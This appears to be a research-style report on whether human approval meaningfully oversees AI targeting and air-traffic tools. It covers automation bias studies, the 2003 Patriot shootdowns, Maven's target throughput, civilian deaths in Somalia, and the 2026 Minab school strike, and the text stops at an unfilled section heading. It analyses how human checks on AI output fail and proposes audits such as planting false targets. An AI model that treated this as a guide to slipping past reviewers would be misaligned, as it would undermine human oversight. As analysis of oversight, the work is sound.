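When tests cannot establish how a system will behave in use, armed forces and air traffic services rely on the person who approves its output. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, telling a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September wanted more than this assurance, objecting that a person can approve a recommendation without the information, time or ability to challenge it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

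Hegseth's claim is about who has the final say, while the witnesses were asking whether that person's judgment makes any difference. One way to tell is to consider how the officer would have responded to a bad recommendation. The approval is a decision if the officer would probably have noticed the problem and refused, but if the officer would have approved it anyway, the software in effect made the choice.

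### What a person needs in order to decide

Richard and colleagues draw on decades of human-factors research to describe what supervision requires. For someone approving recommendations, it comes down to five conditions.

The person approving a machine's proposal needs some information that does not come from the machine. Suppose the software proposes striking a lorry park as a missile store, based on one satellite image. An officer who sees only that image can confirm that it shows lorries, but not that missiles are stored there. An officer who also has that morning's drone video might see people unloading bread.

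The person also needs to understand when the machine fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, lists typical failures of conflict-resolution tools in air traffic control. A tool may solve one conflict but create another, or it may lack information the controller has. A controller who has learned this will check whether the advice creates another conflict before accepting it.

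The third condition is enough time, and the fourth is authority to refuse. Formal authority may not be enough. Officers will refuse less often than they should if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, or if superiors only ask about missed targets. Finally, officers must have few enough items to review. Three minutes may be enough for one target, but an officer who has already checked 200 that day will probably use that time less well.

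Hegseth's statement addresses only who has authority, not what information that person has. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. One man's experience doesn't show how most targeters work. Manson also says that the military knows the software can hallucinate or show bias, but this general knowledge isn't enough for an officer to identify which of the day's targets is wrong.

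SMART's reviewers have more time and authority because they work hours ahead and can decline its advice, but lawmakers have asked whether they know how to judge it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

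Distrust of automation can also kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgment. Telling operators to be more suspicious of software would therefore not make every decision safer.

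Automation bias varies considerably with the person and the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had an incentive to finish quickly.

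This is somewhat reassuring for air traffic control, where expert reviewers have a stake in the result, but less so for a headquarters in a fast campaign, where experts may also have reasons to hurry.

People seem especially vulnerable to wrong AI advice when they cannot find the answer themselves. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by French and Italian researchers in which people received wrong advice from an AI. The questions were evidently hard, since people got only 27% right unaided. With the AI's advice, their accuracy fell to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share who admitted that they did not know fell from 44% to 3%, and paying people for accuracy barely helped. An officer looking at an ambiguous target may be in a similar position, where "I don't know" is often the most useful answer.

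### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

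Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using the wing's taper, the wingtip's shape and the tail's shape. They completed five practice rounds, then ten real ones with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After answering, they received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

The researchers randomly varied three things about the recommendation: whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. This produced eight treatments, and a ninth included no recommendation.

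Kahn and colleagues measured bias using only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves by looking at the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Person did not switch to the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

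The two middle rows are shares of all rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of those. The last row covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and its figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitude to AI and experience with it. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The 95% confidence intervals in the last row are fairly wide (4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public) but do not overlap.

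Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people distrust a correct machine, and it is probably too high. It is based on roughly as many rounds as there were with AI advice in total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed the person's existing answer. People in those rounds could not switch to the AI's answer, so they would be counted as rejecting it. The similarity between the groups may still be meaningful.

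Skill also complicates the comparison. During practice, the cadets got 77% of the aircraft right and the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill doesn't seem to explain all of it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public responded almost the same either way. In the experiment, the testing label had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so cadets gained nothing by relying on it. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. Officers have to rely on similar labels when they are told that a system has passed its tests.

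The results for young officers are encouraging, but they do not show that training made the difference. Cadets also knew more about AI and had chosen a military career, and the study cannot separate the effects of these three factors. It did not measure errors of omission. The cadets also had an easier job than a targeting officer with a long list, because they identified one aircraft at a time and were not under fire.

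### Why better automation can make recovery harder

Someone who rarely has to act gradually stops following the situation closely, which researchers call being "out of the loop". A controller who resolves conflicts by hand has to keep working out where each aircraft is going. If software resolves them, the controller can work for hours without doing this. When the software misses a conflict, the controller must first notice it and then work out where the aircraft are going.

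When the software fails, a controller may not have time to both notice the failure and understand the traffic before acting. Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at 480 knots each, so the gap closes by 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 40 miles apart when the software fails, they will breach the 5-mile minimum separation in about 131 seconds. If the controller takes a minute to notice the failure and another minute to understand the traffic, about 11 seconds remain for the controller to give an instruction and the aircraft to respond.

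Better software weakens human oversight because operators who see fewer failures pay less attention, get less practice and come to expect that nothing will go wrong. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced awareness and made people worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

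*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on 204 students in a simulated air traffic sector. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height. Some of those pairs would have passed safely, so the students still had to judge each one. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30.

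Students with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster. In both groups, students resolved fewer of them when they were more tired or had more work than usual. More surprisingly, students caught more of the software's failures when they trusted it more than usual, whereas an earlier experiment by the same team had found that rising trust slowed people down. Operators' reported trust in a system is therefore not yet a dependable warning sign.

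The participants were students rather than controllers, and the software failed on one conflict in five, a rate no air traffic service would accept. Failures might well surprise people more if they were rarer.

Experiments with professionals are smaller. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026), 20 controllers in Toulouse handled dense traffic for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their brain activity. They had advanced tools for the first eight minutes, no advanced tools for the next eight, and faulty ones for the last eight. One fault was that the conflict solver marked some aircraft as managed when it had done nothing about them. A false label like this is worse than no label, because it gives the controller a reason to stop checking the aircraft.

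Recordings from 17 of the controllers were usable. When controllers performed well, the brain measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort were more closely linked. Borghini and colleagues hope that systems could eventually use such signals to detect when a controller is struggling. Their performance score needs some caution, however, because it divides an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's own rating. If two controllers do equally well, the one who gives themselves a lower rating scores higher.

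Better automation can still make flying safer overall, even if controllers catch a smaller share of its errors. In an invented example, one tool misses 100 conflicts in 10,000 and the controller catches 95 of them, leaving five. A better tool misses only ten, so even if the controller catches just seven, three remain. The advantage disappears if the controller catches fewer than half of the better tool's misses, or if managers respond to the better tool by doubling each controller's traffic, since the same error rates would then leave six conflicts. A service therefore has to measure how well its people recover from the tool's failures as well as how often the tool fails.

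### A time budget for Maven

GZERO Media, citing Manson's account, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models to it and 5,000 a day afterwards. Processing targets at the higher rate would leave less time to check each one unless more people did the checking.

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift every day. To cover 5,000 targets in a day, each would have to review 250, with just under three minutes for each target. The staffing is hypothetical, but it has a loose precedent. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven before 2026 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

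The table shows how far the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 1,000 targets | 14 min 24 s |
| 20 reviewers, 5,000 targets | 2 min 53 s |
| The same, with a quarter of each shift lost to breaks and briefings | 2 min 10 s |
| The same 20 with no breaks, but two people must check each target | 1 min 26 s per person |
| 100 reviewers, 5,000 targets | 14 min 24 s |
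| 20 reviewers, but only 500 of the 5,000 reach them | 28 min 48 s |

Averages also hide the busiest periods. If half the day's targets arrived within two hours and all 20 reviewers were on duty, each target would get less than a minute. Richard and colleagues point out that the software's output in a system like this determines how much each officer has to monitor, so officers have the least time when the fighting is most intense.

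If output rises fivefold, staff must also rise fivefold to keep the same review time per target. An army that buys the software to save staff is unlikely to hire them back as reviewers. Still, 5,000 is the number of targets the system can process, and many may never be considered for a strike, so the last row of the table could be more accurate than the second.

An article in War on the Rocks calculates that the reported pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in the war with Iran leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This common figure assumes that one person made all the decisions, one after another, without a break. Twenty people working in parallel on 12-hour shifts would have more than 14 minutes for each, and staff may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. The figure is a good reason to ask how many people reviewed the strikes and when, but it does not show how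 long each decision took.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A trained crew followed their rules when they approved the Patriot air-defence shot that destroyed the British Tornado, which makes the case difficult for anyone who relies on human approval. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) dates the shooting to 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a day earlier than Scharre's account.

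The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a radar-homing missile coming straight at them, because the Tornado's descent fitted the software's criteria for such missiles. Those criteria covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

The crew checked by sending a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, but got no reply. British investigators concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second, simpler code might have saved the aircraft, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer.

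The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They did not have the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft returning to base. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification equipment was working.

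The crew had about one minute to decide. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

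The crew did not know how often the system made this kind of mistake. The Army psychologist John Hawley recounts that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he found that this information never reached training or procedures. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

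The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software that recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will give as many false alarms as true ones. Crews had learned to treat an alarm as nearly certain. If they had known how often alarms could be false, they would have treated one as a reason to look for more evidence.

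The crew had only one symbol to judge and were free to hold their fire, but they lacked information, an idea of the system's weaknesses and enough time. A person who can reject a system's output but has none of these is not much of a safeguard.

Ten days later, a battery in automatic mode fired at a missile that did not exist and shot down an F/A-18. The person in charge may not have known that there was a decision to make. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar seeker, found none and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

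An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the board knew how the episode had ended, while the officer had seconds to work it out. Hawley also argues that the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. The two national inquiries into the Tornado also differed over what was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's identification equipment and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules. The British inquiry also listed the rules as a contributory factor.

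Hawley concludes from this experience that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In 1992, he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. After 2003, the Army added more checks before firing and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. That would have prevented the Tornado shooting, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask.

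Misidentifications have continued since the Patriot cases. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Can better design rescue human oversight?

Defenders of decision-support systems reasonably answer that people also make mistakes without machines. Examples include the *Vincennes* and the young adults who identified barely half the aircraft in practice. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, reviewers accepted fewer than half of the plans that stressed human crews had drawn up. A fair test of a targeting system would therefore compare the number of wrongful strikes with and without it. This argument supports using the software, but it doesn't show that a human decides, because if the results are better because the machine is good, they would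 be better even if nobody checked.

Speed could also free time for difficult cases. If 4,500 of the 5,000 targets are straightforward and get one minute each, 9,900 of the 14,400 minutes remain for the other 500, or nearly 20 minutes each. This works only if the targets are sorted correctly. If software does the sorting and classifies 50 difficult targets as straightforward, those 50 get one minute each, even though they most need a person's attention. So far, this argument rests on arithmetic, and the experiments described here did not test it on targeting staff.

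The War on the Rocks article proposes strengthening review with a second AI system, a "red team" that would look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed strike. It might flag, for instance, that a lawful strike on a commander would wreck secret ceasefire talks. The proposal is plausible but untested, and the article acknowledges that questioning the machines could use up the time they save. A second system that shares the first one's data or training may also miss the same problems, which would be a common-cause failure.

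The evidence on displays is mixed. Richard and colleagues report that showing operators more about what a system is doing tends to improve their awareness and performance. But some displays add to the mental load or help with one task and not another. Explanations can also increase over-reliance, because a fluent reason makes a wrong answer seem more plausible. A display that shows the evidence against a classification, such as a second aircraft flying alongside the supposed missile, may be more useful than one that explains why the software chose it, though this is a guess that researchers could test cheaply.

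Another approach is to vary how much the software does, so that people keep some of the work. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe research on a digital assistant for controllers that adjusts its help to match demand and aims to keep the controller engaged and in charge. Griffiths and colleagues suggest reducing automation when an operator's state makes a slow recovery likely. But their studies disagree about which states predict a slow recovery, so designers do not yet know what should trigger the reduction.

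Training has somewhat better support. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, and the Patriot inquiries show what can go wrong without it. But Hawley, who worked on Patriot for 35 years, considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are bad at staying alert for rare events. The commander who asked him to investigate described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Training can teach a crew how to respond in an emergency, but it is less clear that it can keep them alert until one happens.

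Richard and colleagues also recommend recording when operators refuse a recommendation and why. Approval rates alone are hard to interpret, since they rise both when the software improves and when people stop checking. If officers refuse 1% of targets, the software may be right 99% of the time, with officers catching every mistake, or it may be wrong 10% of the time, with officers catching only a tenth of its mistakes. Recorded reasons would help, because an officer who writes "drone video shows a bakery" has used independent information.

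Supervisors could tell the two situations apart more directly by inserting known errors into the list during exercises and counting how many the officers catch. If they planted 50 false targets among 5,000, approval would be an effective check if the officers refused 45 of them, but not if they refused only five. The result would apply mainly to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and officers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would three weeks into a war.

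## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and Iran

Outsiders have tried to find out whether people chose the wrong targets, and why, in US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They have to work backwards from casualty reports, satellite images and leaks because, unlike supervisors who plant false targets in an exercise, they don't know the right answers.

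### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia over two-year periods before and after the Maven software arrived. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the analysis with the news site The Intercept on 18 November 2026. The arrival date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

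| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose by a factor of 2.4. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19. Software that finds targets faster could explain the first 35 deaths even if every target was valid. The other 19 would suggest worse choices of target or a greater willingness to accept civilian deaths.

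The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak, though. The rate rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Two or three unusually deadly strikes could also account for the 19 deaths.

Nobody has a complete count of the dead. Airwars builds its record from military statements, local and international news, social media and internal documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law (The Intercept, 2020). Its earlier tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, whereas US forces have confirmed five. The minimums in the table total 104 for four years alone, so the November analysis seems to include incidents that the earlier tally left out, perhaps because the reporting on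 them was weaker.

The US military's own figures for civilian casualties are probably far too low. In 2018, US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two credible. The Intercept (2019) found signs that the command may have counted every man of military age as a combatant. A constant undercount has little effect on a before-and-after comparison. But if local reporting became more thorough after 2017, Airwars' count would rise even if the number of deaths did not.

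### Other explanations for the rise

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

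Looser rules would lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table. Amnesty International blamed the looser rules in 2019 for fatal mistakes and misidentifications, according to another Intercept article (2019), although Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a later investigation of 884 air operations also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

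Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023) recounts that a strike on 1 April 2018 killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a ride with some men that morning. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a secret military inquiry blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The inquiry still found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. These deaths fall in the second period, so they add to the rise whether or not Maven contributed to them.

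How much the troops used Maven is also doubtful. The first version marked people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven cannot have caused any rise in deaths while it was disconnected. Once it was running again, a wrong detection could harm someone only if a person acted on it.

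A monthly count of strikes and deaths would help separate these causes. If both began to rise when the rules changed, before any software arrived, the rules would be the more likely cause.

In The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that establishing its role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. This is more modest than the headline, which suggests the software is to blame. Shabibi's claim seems fair, but the lack of disclosure could hide a benefit as easily as a harm. Maven could have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more, and total deaths would still have risen.

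The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir replied in general terms that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen.

A case from Syria is more informative about the software than the Somali totals are. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the village of Barisha. The ground commander then called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later said that he was in the vehicle with two friends, and that the attack killed them and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

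Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about who was inside, which vehicle-recognition software cannot determine. The detection still mattered, because the commander could not have attacked the vehicle without knowing it was there.

### Maven in the campaign against Iran

Maven was a different kind of system by 2026. According to Kraus, the Army first tested the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020, after both periods in the Somali comparison. By the time of the war with Iran, the system merged more than 150 data inputs and could propose targets and strikes. The performance of an object detector in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of how Maven performed in Iran.

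US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration put the total by 31 March at 11,000, or about 340 a day. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) notes that far more sites were hit in the opening days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

Officials have mostly talked about Maven's speed. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". His statement is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions, unless Whitworth was using "decisions" loosely.

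Before earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes with Maven, according to officials involved in a Pentagon investigation (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

### The strike on the school in Minab

The school was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Amnesty International (2026) cites US officials, who said the strikes on Iran began at 9:45 local time on 28 February, and the provincial governor, who said the school was hit an hour later. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds.

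The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that a barrier and a separate entrance had divided the school from the base since 2016. The Los Angeles Times says that satellite images show this work complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

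The main US intelligence database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst reportedly noted that the site had changed, but in a system not connected to the database used for targeting, so the people choosing targets would find the note only if they knew where to look. According to ARY News, US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, later created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

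The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays another New York Times finding, that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is slightly puzzling, because images from seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. The images may have been older or less sharp than the report suggests, or nobody may have checked them for signs of a school.

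The site was one of the candidates entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. It then passed the remaining stages of review. Under US doctrine, the people who assess a target include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but none of them stopped this strike.

The Pentagon and Centcom teams responsible for preventing civilian harm did not review the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. This was partly because planners had decided not to involve them and partly because of staff cuts. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. A review would have included mapping the site's civilian surroundings, but the officials could not say whether it would have been enough to raise doubts about the target.

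The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gives a somewhat different account. It concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify this adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, but they involve different failures. An old database entry explains why planners mistook a school for a base, but not why they would believe a particular person was there. That belief would have required recent intelligence, which should have given somebody a reason to look at the site again.

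The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and was reckless, not merely negligent. US officials have said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict.

Estimates of the number killed range from at least 156 to 182. The lowest is the UN mission's, reported in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168, and Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* gives at least 175. The highest is the sum of the 168 students and 14 teachers that ARY News reported in March. It is probably too high, since PressTV was still giving 168 as the total in July and the Iranian state has no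 obvious reason to understate it. The Los Angeles Times reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

### The unpublished investigation

By early March, a preliminary military review had found that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran, and a full investigation began that month. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review.

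Officials said in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published a report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

The most detailed account of what went wrong inside Centcom therefore comes from unnamed officials. They were directly involved in the investigation but said they could share only part of what they knew. Readers cannot check whether the officials chose details that put the blame on the software, the staff cuts or someone else's database.

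### What part the software played

The false classification came from outside Maven. According to the officials, the uncorrected entry went into the software, which then listed the school as a recommended target. They also said that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality, but added that people who use such tools often understand them differently from the contract.

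If this is right, a check disappeared because some staff assumed that the software was doing it. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said that it had already found some anomalies, so software can evidently do part of this check, and Minab was not the only site with something wrong in its file. The new function could also make staff more complacent if they treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

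Merging data into one picture can also make a single old error look like several pieces of evidence. For example, a target may have a military label, precise coordinates and a high priority. If the coordinates came from the same file as the label, and the software set the priority because of the label, the three together amount to only one reason for a strike.

### Bad data or missing checks

One view is that the Minab strike resulted from human and data errors, and that AI was incidental. The database was wrong, so planners using it would have mistaken the school for a base even without Maven. The entry's history supports this view. It stayed wrong for years when nobody was rushing to finish a target list, and the analyst's 2019 note did not lead anyone to correct it.

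American forces have also misidentified civilians without using Maven. A drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, and Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on delays in supplying the military with AI for its drone video.

Critics of the software accept that the entry was wrong but argue that this is only half an explanation:

1. Any large target database contains outdated entries.
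2. Reviewers who look at recent information can catch many of them.
3. The demand for more than 1,000 targets in a day, which Maven helped staff to meet, left less time to look.
4. Some staff also trusted the software to check the data for them.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second has good support in this case, because commercial satellite images showed the football pitch, and the UN mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian building.

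The third premise has a gap. The work that shrank from hours to minutes was preparing target lists, which included judging how each target fitted the operation's aims. Finding out what a building is used for may have been a separate job with its own timetable. The officials say the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, but that order came from the administration. Maven helped staff to meet it, and nobody has shown how many targets they would have prepared without Maven, or how carefully they would have checked them. The fourth premise depends entirely on the unnamed officials.

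Speed can also add mistakes simply by making more strikes possible. If one approved target in 2,000 is a civilian building that the database lists as military, a campaign against 11,000 targets will hit five or six such buildings on average, so a low error rate is not enough to defend the software.

Both sides can agree that the school would probably have survived if somebody had corrected the entry. They disagree about whether a reviewer with more time and less trust in the software would have caught the error. On the evidence so far, the bad entry came first and Maven did not cause it, but checking recent images could have revealed it. Misplaced trust in Maven seems to have been one reason the checks failed, though it is still unclear how much it mattered compared with the rushed schedule and the staff cuts.

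### Records that could separate the explanations

An earlier strike suggests that some of the necessary records may not exist. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

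When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

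The simplest improvement would be to record in each strike file whether software found, classified or ranked the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, so such labelling is feasible. The label would have to specify the type of software, because an object detector and a language model make different mistakes. If strikes in Somalia were labelled this way, researchers could compare those with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement. They would still have to allow for the possibility that troops used Maven mainly on the harder targets.

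For Minab, the history of the database entry would show when somebody last reviewed it and whether anyone responsible for it had seen the 2019 note. Access logs would show which images the reviewers opened and for how long. If an imagery specialist spent 20 minutes on a recent picture and still saw a military base, extra time would probably not have saved the school. If nobody opened a recent picture, investigators would need to know whether the reviewers had no time, had no such picture or thought Maven had already checked. Saved copies of the reviewers' screens would show whether Maven displayed the age of the entry, and training materials might explain why staff expected Maven to detect old data.

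Investigators could also test the effects of tempo and trust by giving experienced targeting staff a set of files that includes some outdated entries. The files would cover sites other than Minab, which everyone would recognise. Half the staff would see the files in Maven with its rankings, and half would see the same information without the rankings. Within each half, some would have three minutes per target and others 30. If the staff with 30 minutes caught many more outdated entries, tempo would be an important cause of such errors. If those using Maven missed more even with 30 minutes, that would suggest that people check less carefully when the software has already ranked the targets.

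## Delegated authority and responsibility

Even complete records of the Minab strike would not establish who was entitled to make each decision or who should answer for the deaths. There are three competing standards for how much of a decision a commander may hand over to software.

### Three standards

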